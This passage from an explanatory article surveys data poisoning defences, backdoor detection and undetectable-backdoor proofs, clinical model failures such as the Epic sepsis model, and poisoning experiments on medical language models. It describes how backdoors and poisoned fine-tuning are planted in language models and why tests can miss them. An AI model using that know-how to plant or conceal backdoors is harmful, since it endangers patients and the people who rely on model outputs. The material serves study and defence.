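| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A model trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images, five per class, misses most of what it could learn from the full set. It underfits in that sense, although the cause is too little data rather than too limited a model class. Voting recovers some of the loss because the models make different mistakes, but 44.5% accuracy is still far below the 95% an ordinary network reaches. Using more models doesn't guarantee a stronger certificate, because weak models split their votes. Nine changes is also few compared with the 500 poisoned images in Han and colleagues' tests. However, the certificates are somewhat pessimistic,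 since they assume the attacker can choose different poison for every test image.

If the attacker can change only labels, the defence loses much less accuracy, because all the models can share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images and only the labels need to be split among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and the predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

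*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers an explanation for why these defences have such large drawbacks. The conjecture is that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict well, a training set of size $N$ can tolerate at most a number of poisoned examples proportional to $N/n$. Voting comes close to this limit, since the developer can split the data into about $N/n$ useful parts and the vote can stay correct even if somewhat fewer than half are corrupted. If the conjecture is true, the best way to strengthen certificates is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

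Researchers have also found better ways to use the votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the top two answers. If 80 of the 100 models that backed other answers prefer the winner, the 700 to 200 vote becomes 780 to 220. Overturning the second round then takes more than 280 poisoned examples, although an attacker may need fewer to change which answers reach it. The run-off raised certified accuracy (the share of test images that are correct and certified) by up to 4.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 compared with Finite Aggregation. A version that used more computation for the individual models gained up to 27 points in some settings.

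In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described voting as the state of the art against arbitrary poisoning. Their own work improves the guarantee against changed labels. The basic certificate assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a model's vote, so if ten models vote 7 to 2, it guarantees only that the prediction will survive two changed labels. If each model can be shown to withstand 39 changed labels, an attacker who has to change three models' votes must change at least 120 labels, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive 119.

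On CIFAR-10, this method certified predictions against a median of 219 changed labels with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it certified them against 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. Splitting the data among many models can therefore waste the robustness of a good model. The 219 is not a record, since Levine and Feizi's ensemble had reached 392 with a different kind of model. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

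Splitting the training data hurts accuracy especially badly when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which deals with data such as networks of linked documents, splitting into 100 parts reduced accuracy to just over 20%, though filling in missing labels before the vote generally restored it to between 70% and 80%. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to text by treating the choice of each next token as a classification. This requires training several models on separate parts of the text and running all of them for every token.

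### Auditing the finished model

An auditor who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct a trigger. For each label, the auditor searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to many different inputs. Suppose changing nine pixels makes the model read almost any digit as a 0, while most other labels require changing about 60 or more. The label 0 then probably has a backdoor. The search can also find natural features, such as the tennis ball that changes an ImageNet model's answer, and it may miss kinds of trigger it wasn't designed to find, such as a style of writing.

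In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested reconstruction on language models with a backdoor that activated only when the input contained every string in a set. An existing search method suggested likely strings, and the poisoned model's responses showed which inputs set off the backdoor. A second model then learned the rule from those inputs. With one or two strings, this took no more examples than learning from the attacker's own labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the response the attacker had planted, which real auditors often don't have.

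An auditor can run behavioural tests without a theory of what the trigger looks like, by asking the model many questions and checking the answers for signs of an unwanted preference or rule. Draganov and colleagues found that such audits sometimes revealed their attack, but worked less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger. If one test input in a million contains the trigger, an auditor needs about three million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits with provenance records and checks on the data.

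### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that undetectable backdoors can exist, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one construction, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer if the input contains a valid signature, and its normal answer otherwise. An auditor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input where the backdoor changes the answer.

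That auditor can't see inside the model. The paper's second construction hides a backdoor even from an auditor who can see inside, but it only works for a simpler type of model, which picks its features at random and then learns how to weight them. The attacker tampers with the random choice of features and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered features from random ones.

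Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only supply labelled data can't achieve the same secrecy. Suppose training on 10,000 labelled examples produces a model that responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs. The training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run it and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't plant it by supplying labelled data.

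Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the poisoned models told new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The poisoned models had still memorised many of their training examples, on which they were 82% to 87% accurate.

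The two results don't contradict each other, because they assume different attackers and defenders.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | The finished model | Answers to queries | The defender can't detect the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The randomness used in training | Full access to the model | The defender can't detect the backdoor |
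| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned data | Full access, plus as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can reconstruct the rule |

Kaneko's defender already holds thousands of labelled triggers and so knows that there is a backdoor, whereas most model owners don't have even one trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining such examples is a separate problem, and that reconstructing a rule differs from detecting a backdoor. The argument also leaves out poisoned inputs that the attacker has specially optimised, so it doesn't cover attacks such as gradient matching.

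A model owner's defences depend on who trained the model. A company that trains on outside data with its own code and random numbers blocks both attackers in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, but still has to find examples of any trigger planted through the data. A company that buys a finished model can't rule out a hidden signature check by querying it. Kaneko points to later research by Goldwasser and colleagues on removing backdoors without first detecting them, the natural option when no examples of the trigger are available.

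## What these failures have done in medicine and other high-stakes uses

Overfitting, leakage and shortcuts have all undermined models that people used, or planned to use, for serious decisions. Most of these failures had more than one cause, and in some the cause is disputed. Poisoning has damaged medical models in experiments, but there appears to be no public record of a confirmed attack on a deployed clinical, credit or justice model.

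### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Official figures took a week or two to appear. Google's engineers tested 50 million common search terms one at a time and combined the best 45. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures in weeks the engineers had not used for fitting.

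The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that a later version had overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, at one point putting it at more than twice the actual level. A simple projection from official figures several weeks old did better.

Lazer and colleagues pointed out that Google had searched 50 million terms for a match to only 1,152 data points, but that alone can't explain the failure. If the data points were independent, the best of 50 million useless terms would reach a correlation of only about 0.16 by chance. But the points were weekly figures from nine regions over about four winters, so any search term that peaked in winter would match them well, which is why the engineers had to discard terms about high school basketball. The model had partly learned to track the season, a shortcut that failed when flu arrived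 in spring. The held-out weeks couldn't reveal the problem because they covered one more ordinary winter.

The later overestimates probably had other causes as well. News coverage of flu prompts healthy people to search for it, and Google kept changing how its search engine suggested terms. Both changed how searches related to illness after the model was trained.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

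In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual results from 0.54 to 0.72. Two of the studies used Michigan patients from overlapping periods, so the results are not fully independent. Epic's patient deterioration index nearly matched the company's own tests, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.80, but its end-of-life model fell from 0.89 in Epic's tests to 0.76.

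The main suspected cause is how Epic labelled its training data. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. This is a form of leakage, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, and the order then helps the model "predict" it.

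Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tried to measure this effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they used only scores from before any sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria.

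Part of that fall comes from the method. Kamran and colleagues represented each hospitalisation by its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, which allows about 15 scores, while the others typically stayed 86 hours and had about 260 chances to reach a high score. If the scores were independent random numbers, this difference would lower the AUC from 0.5 to about 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much smaller, but it still lowers the AUC, and a result of 0.47 doesn't prove that the model was worse than chance. The figure of 0.87 is biased upwards, because patients with sepsis stayed about three times as long as the others.

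Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients. Both sides could be right, since even a model that ranks patients poorly can speed up treatment for some of them.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses many decision trees, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Three studies from 2026 tested it:

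- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared locally tuned copies with the first version in four health systems.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores.
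- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested the standard copy in three other Massachusetts hospitals, again silently.

The table shows results per hospital visit. The last column is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

| Test | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Correct alerts |
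|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 study | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version beat the first at all four health systems, so the improvement is real. Comparing the newer results with the 2021 figure of 0.63 overstates it, because the newer studies included many emergency patients who soon went home, and it is easy to rank a patient with sepsis above most of them. The AUC was highest, at 0.90 and 0.92, in the two systems where half of all visits lasted less than about five hours. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

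Leakage also seems to have shrunk. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC when they used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But AUC fell to 0.75 with scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

Clinicians in the four health systems could see the alerts. Because the study defined sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, which makes a large effect less likely. They also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

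Results also depend on whether a study scores individual predictions or whole visits. When Tuttle and colleagues scored individual predictions instead of visits, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. The other two studies found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for individual predictions over the next 8 or 12 hours. Their copies of the model were locally trained or tuned, which may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, did not raise their model's AUC.

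None of the three studies measured whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

### COVID-19 in chest images

Early in the pandemic, researchers published hundreds of models meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, often with accuracy close to 100%. Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021) screened 2,212 papers, examined 62 in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

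One common mistake was to compare X-rays from adults who had COVID-19 with a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five. A model could then score well by telling adults from children. Some public collections also contained copies of images from other collections, so researchers who combined them risked having the same X-ray in both the training and test sets.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks that were almost perfect on held-out X-rays from the same sources as the training images, but much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. When they looked for shortcuts, they found that the networks relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. These features helped distinguish positive from negative images because the two groups came from different places.

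The cause is clearer here than in the sepsis case, although leakage and shortcuts often occurred together. The harm is less clear, because Roberts and colleagues reviewed research papers rather than patient outcomes.

### Predicting who will reoffend

COMPAS is a commercial tool that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer had reported an accuracy of about 68%. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) used records of 7,214 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years 65.4% of the time. A regression on two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right 66.8% of the time. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again, so predicting no new arrest for every defendant would have been right about 55% of the time.

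Overfitting doesn't explain this result, since the tool did nearly as well as its developer had claimed. Its complexity added surprisingly little. Many reports contrasted the two features with the 137 items in the COMPAS questionnaire, but the developer replied that the risk score uses only six inputs.

Dressel and Farid also tried a more flexible classifier, which did no better than the regression. The regression's errors therefore probably don't come from the model being too simple, but it remains unclear whether better features would help or whether reoffending is mostly unpredictable from a defendant's record. The Fragile Families Challenge left the same question open. The labels are also a problem because they record arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

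### Poisoned medical models in the laboratory

Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with generated medical misinformation. The models produced harmful medical statements more often. When the attack targeted vaccines, 2,000 fake articles that cost about $5 to generate increased harmful content by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Checking the models' output against a database of established medical relationships caught about 92% of the harmful content.

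Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, poisoned already trained models by fine-tuning them on real patient notes paired with harmful advice. GPT-4o recommended vaccines for 99.5% of patients after fine-tuning on clean answers, but for only 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. Its rate of recommending a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

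In most of the nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the poisoned models' benchmark scores were similar to those of clean models, but two comparisons show drops of 3.7 and 6.5 percentage points, each more than three standard errors. Yang and colleagues describe the scores as similar, but an owner who had a clean copy of the model for comparison might have noticed these drops.

This attack also needed a substantial share of poisoned examples, and its success grew with that share. By contrast, the language-model backdoors described earlier needed only about 250 documents at every model size. A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues were changing the model's advice to patients in general, without using a rare trigger. Without a trigger, clean examples directly contradict the poisoned ones, as in the invoice attack.

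Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, apply such results to hospitals. They open with a hypothetical radiology system that misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients because an insider added about 250 poisoned images to a million. Their eight attack scenarios are also hypothetical, "not documented incidents". They estimate, based on expert judgement, that an attack would often go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months.

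They also conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough whatever the size of the dataset, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that general. They cite the BadNets experiments, which used handwritten digits and traffic signs, as evidence for image networks trained on 10,000 to a million images. Yang and colleagues' results also show that the share of poisoned examples can matter. The scenarios still help identify who could tamper with hospital data, such as technicians and records staff whose ordinary jobs let them add examples.

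### Why accidents leave more evidence than attacks

Abtahi and colleagues combined published experiments with invented scenarios and did not search hospitals for attacks, so their paper can't show that none has occurred. The spam-filter campaigns and other reported attacks described earlier show that people try to poison deployed models, but those models did not make clinical, credit or court decisions.

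Accidental failures are much easier to document. Anyone with suitable patient records can compare a model's predictions with what happened, as the sepsis researchers did without access to Epic's training data. A faulty model also tends to fail at many hospitals, so several teams can find the same problem. The record is still incomplete because many hospitals adopt prediction tools without testing them on their own patients.

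A backdoor can pass the same tests, because ordinary records don't contain the trigger. Investigators who notice strange errors need the training data to show that poisoning caused them, and further evidence to show that it was deliberate. The vendor usually holds the data and has commercial reasons not to publicise an attack. In the hypothetical radiology case, the pattern of missed cancers also resembles existing inequalities in care, so doctors could attribute it to those inequalities rather than to an attack.

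Nobody has published a systematic search for poisoning in deployed clinical, credit and justice models, or measured how many attacks such a search would miss. If inspectors checked 300 randomly chosen models with a method that catches every attack and found no poison, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such models are poisoned. If the method caught only one attack in twenty, that limit would rise to about 20%.

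The lack of confirmed poisoning cases doesn't suggest that hidden attacks are common, either. Someone who wants a loan can lie on the application, and a corrupt insider can alter one patient's record. Both are simpler than poisoning a model and waiting for its owner to retrain it.

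## What evidence justifies trusting a trained model

People usually trust a model because it did well on a test. How much that proves depends on how many cases the test contained, where they came from and whether the developers had used them before.

### What a test without errors proves

Suppose a hospital tries a diagnostic model on $n$ new patients and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

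$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

This is at most 5% once $pn$ reaches $\ln 20$, which is just under 3. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $3/n$. With 3,000 patients, the limit is 0.1%. The 95% describes the test, which a model with an error rate of 0.1% or more would get through without an error at most 5% of the time. One error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. To support a claim of less than one error in a million, the hospital would need about three million patients and no errors.

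The bound fails if the test set isn't fresh. Suppose the hospital tries 20 models on the same 3,000 patients, and each has a true error rate of 0.1%. If the models err independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one makes no errors on the test. If the hospital fixed the list of 20 in advance, it can correct for this by using $6/n$ instead of $3/n$, which means testing 6,000 patients to get the same 0.1% bound. No such simple correction works if the developers used earlier results on these patients to improve the models.

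Related cases also weaken the evidence. If the 3,000 cases are ten scans each from 300 people, and the model tends to be right or wrong on all of a person's scans together, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent cases would, and the limit is close to 1%.

The limit also applies only to the population that the hospital tested. A model with an error rate of 0.1% could be making all its errors on a group that makes up 1% of the patients, and be wrong about 10% of that group. At another hospital, where this group makes up 40% of patients, the same model would be wrong 4% of the time. The test gives no limit for any kinds of patient that the second hospital sees and the first does not.

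A model can pass a test perfectly and still have a backdoor, because ordinary cases almost never contain the trigger. The test may correctly show that the model errs on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary inputs, but that bound only covers inputs that arrive by chance, and an attacker chooses which inputs get the trigger.

A clean test rules out underfitting more reliably than it rules out overfitting or poisoned training data, because an underfitted model makes errors on ordinary cases. The model may still underfit a group too small to show up in the test.

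### What other kinds of evidence add

External validation means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where its developers got theirs. It exposed the weakness of the first Epic sepsis model. For a claim that a model works at hospitals in general, the sample size is the number of hospitals tested. A model that does well at five hospitals picked at random could still fail at up to 45% of all hospitals, by the same calculation as before ($0.55^5$ is about 5%). Adding more patients from the same five hospitals doesn't lower that limit.

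Results by subgroup show whether a good average hides a bad result for some patients, but they need a lot of data. If the hospital divides its 3,000 patients into 20 equal groups, each has 150 patients, and finding no errors in one group supports only the claim that its error rate is below 2%. If no group has any errors, a claim about all 20 at once can only put their error rates below 4%.

Provenance records narrow down who could have tampered with the training data, though they don't show whether the model is accurate. A certificate rules out attacks that no test could find, but only if the attacker made no more changes than it allows. Provenance records can help justify that assumption. If they show that outsiders supplied at most 40 examples, and the certificate for a prediction covers 50 arbitrary changes, then outsiders could not have changed that prediction by poisoning the data.

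Monitoring after deployment can reveal that the world has changed since the test, but how quickly it does so depends on how often the model errs. Suppose a hospital learns the right answer for 1,000 cases a week. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, weekly errors rise from about 10 to about 20, roughly three standard deviations above the expected count. If it doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, reaching the same level of evidence takes about nine weeks. Monitoring also can't prevent the errors it counts, and a backdoor that an attacker uses twice a year won't noticeably change the weekly average.

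A model can also abstain by passing uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases, and the least certain fifth of cases contains 70% of the errors. If the model abstains on that fifth, its error rate on the rest falls to 3.75%. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to set the certainty threshold for abstaining so that, with high probability, the error rate on the remaining cases stays below a chosen limit. On ImageNet, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that a network's top five guesses would include the right label at least 98% of the time, provided that it answered for only about 60% of the images.

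Such a guarantee again assumes that new cases resemble the tested ones. Abstention helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and shortcuts and backdoors can make it confidently wrong. The network that misread the stop sign bearing a Post-it note was 95% confident. Erik Jones and colleagues (2021) found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups, even when it raises average accuracy.

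### Do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

People who review a model's output often miss its mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced ones did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%. Wrong suggestions should be rarer in real use, which could make reviewers less watchful.

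Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Accuracy was 73.0% without a model and 75.9% with predictions from a reasonably good one. It fell to 61.7% with a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw pictures marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the biased model. Their accuracy was 64.0%, but the difference from 61.7% was small enough to be chance.

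Reviewers can also overrule a model that is right. In a review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better. This weakens the case for human review as a safeguard, because companies tend to deploy models for tasks where the model does at least as well as people.

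In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used a model to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The radiologists found at least as many cancers as with the usual two radiologists per mammogram, with 44% less reading work. The trial shows that the combined system worked, but not how often the radiologists corrected the model.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on a model's wrong suggestions when the interface made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the suggestion. Participants least liked the interfaces that reduced this reliance most.

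Human review probably works best where a person can judge the case independently. Anyone can see that a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, but a doctor has no comparable way to check a prediction that a patient will develop sepsis in six hours. A hospital that relies on reviewers should measure how many errors they catch by slipping known wrong answers into a trial run.

### Simple models or more accurate ones?

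Another way to check a model is to read it. A person can follow an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, from input to prediction. Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions, instead of complex models with a separate explanation added afterwards. An added explanation can't match the complex model on every input, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

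Rudin also disputes that simpler models are less accurate. She writes that simple and complex methods often differ little in accuracy when the data is a table with meaningful columns. One model she cites predicts rearrest from three rules about age, sex and previous offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS. She also argues that when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. D'Amour and colleagues saw a danger in having many equally good models, because some of them rely on shortcuts.

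The case for complex models is strongest for images, sound and text, where individual raw inputs mean little. In the poisoning experiments by Lu and colleagues, logistic regression misread 7.7% of clean handwritten digits, while a convolutional network misread 0.9%. Rudin replies that researchers can build interpretable networks for images too, such as ones that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, and that some of these come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) makes a different objection, that careful evidence that a model works is worth more than an account of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have often been misled by treatments that had a plausible mechanism but no good trial.

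People who can see how a model works may still miss its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's inner workings predicted its behaviour better but were worse at spotting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

London's argument holds if the trial is sound, but the evidence for a model is often a test set with the same faults as the training data. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe how researchers in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less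 often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the pattern to send these patients home could have killed them. The researchers decided against the neural network because it might have learned this pattern and others like it, and nobody would be able to see them. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was about as accurate as the best complex ones, and people could see the asthma pattern in it.

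Reading the model exposed a flaw that a held-out test would have missed, because the asthma rule would have improved the test score. Interpretability is therefore most useful against shortcuts and leakage. It helps less with underfitting, which shows up as errors anyway, or with overfitting to random noise, since a coefficient that is too large by chance looks much like any other.

Inspecting a model's weights can expose some poisoning. Suppose logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero and learns handwritten digits by plain gradient descent. Each example changes a pixel's weight in proportion to that pixel's brightness, so a corner pixel that is dark in every training image keeps a weight of exactly zero. Any other value means that some training image was bright there, as it would be if someone had planted a white square in that corner. There is no such simple check for deep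 networks. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that common methods for explaining these networks were ineffective at revealing shortcuts the user didn't already suspect.

For tabular data, it makes sense to fit a simple model first and switch to a complex one only if it performs meaningfully better on new cases. For images, the gain in accuracy from a complex model is often too large to give up, and money is better spent on external tests.

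### What the law requires and what is only advice

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but as of October 2026 its main duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems. These include credit scoring and many medical devices that use AI. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to manage where their data came from, how people labelled them, what they are assumed to measure and what gaps they have. Training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative", including of the groups on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the setting in which it will operate. The data must be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

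According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, they must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training. They must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, though only "where appropriate". Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or a minimum number of test cases, so providers could comply with very different amounts of evidence. Technical standards should eventually supply some of this detail, but they are late.

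That delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that has lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old models unchanged, although a changing population can make such models unreliable.

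In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before companies can sell them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes to an approved device generally require a further application, unless they follow a plan the FDA has already reviewed and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. These recommendations are not binding, but the requirement for authorisation is. A plan for regular retraining should also provide fresh test cases for each version, or the company will gradually overfit its test set.

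The FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI. In it, the agency asks how to monitor a device built on another company's model. The paper is not even draft guidance and creates no current expectations, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The most detailed official recommendations on poisoning are advisory. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it. The agencies recommend recording the origin of data and every later change in a signed log that nobody can secretly rewrite, and stopping a training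 run if the data fail a signature check. They also recommend removing near-duplicates, which can cause overfitting, and keeping training and evaluation data separate.

Some of the advice from the NSA and its partners is weaker than it looks. They suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised, but a supplier won't know about a well-made attack. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. That works against the false invoices, but extra clean data hardly weakened a backdoor in the language-model experiments that Souly and colleagues published later that year.

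The agencies' rule of thumb for telling poisoning from ordinary change is also unreliable. They consider slow changes in performance more likely to be drift (natural change in the inputs) and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. But one of their examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change a model's inputs abruptly. An attacker who poisons a little of each update would produce the slow decline the agencies associate with drift. The speed of a change can help an investigator decide where to look first, but finding the cause requires checking the data.
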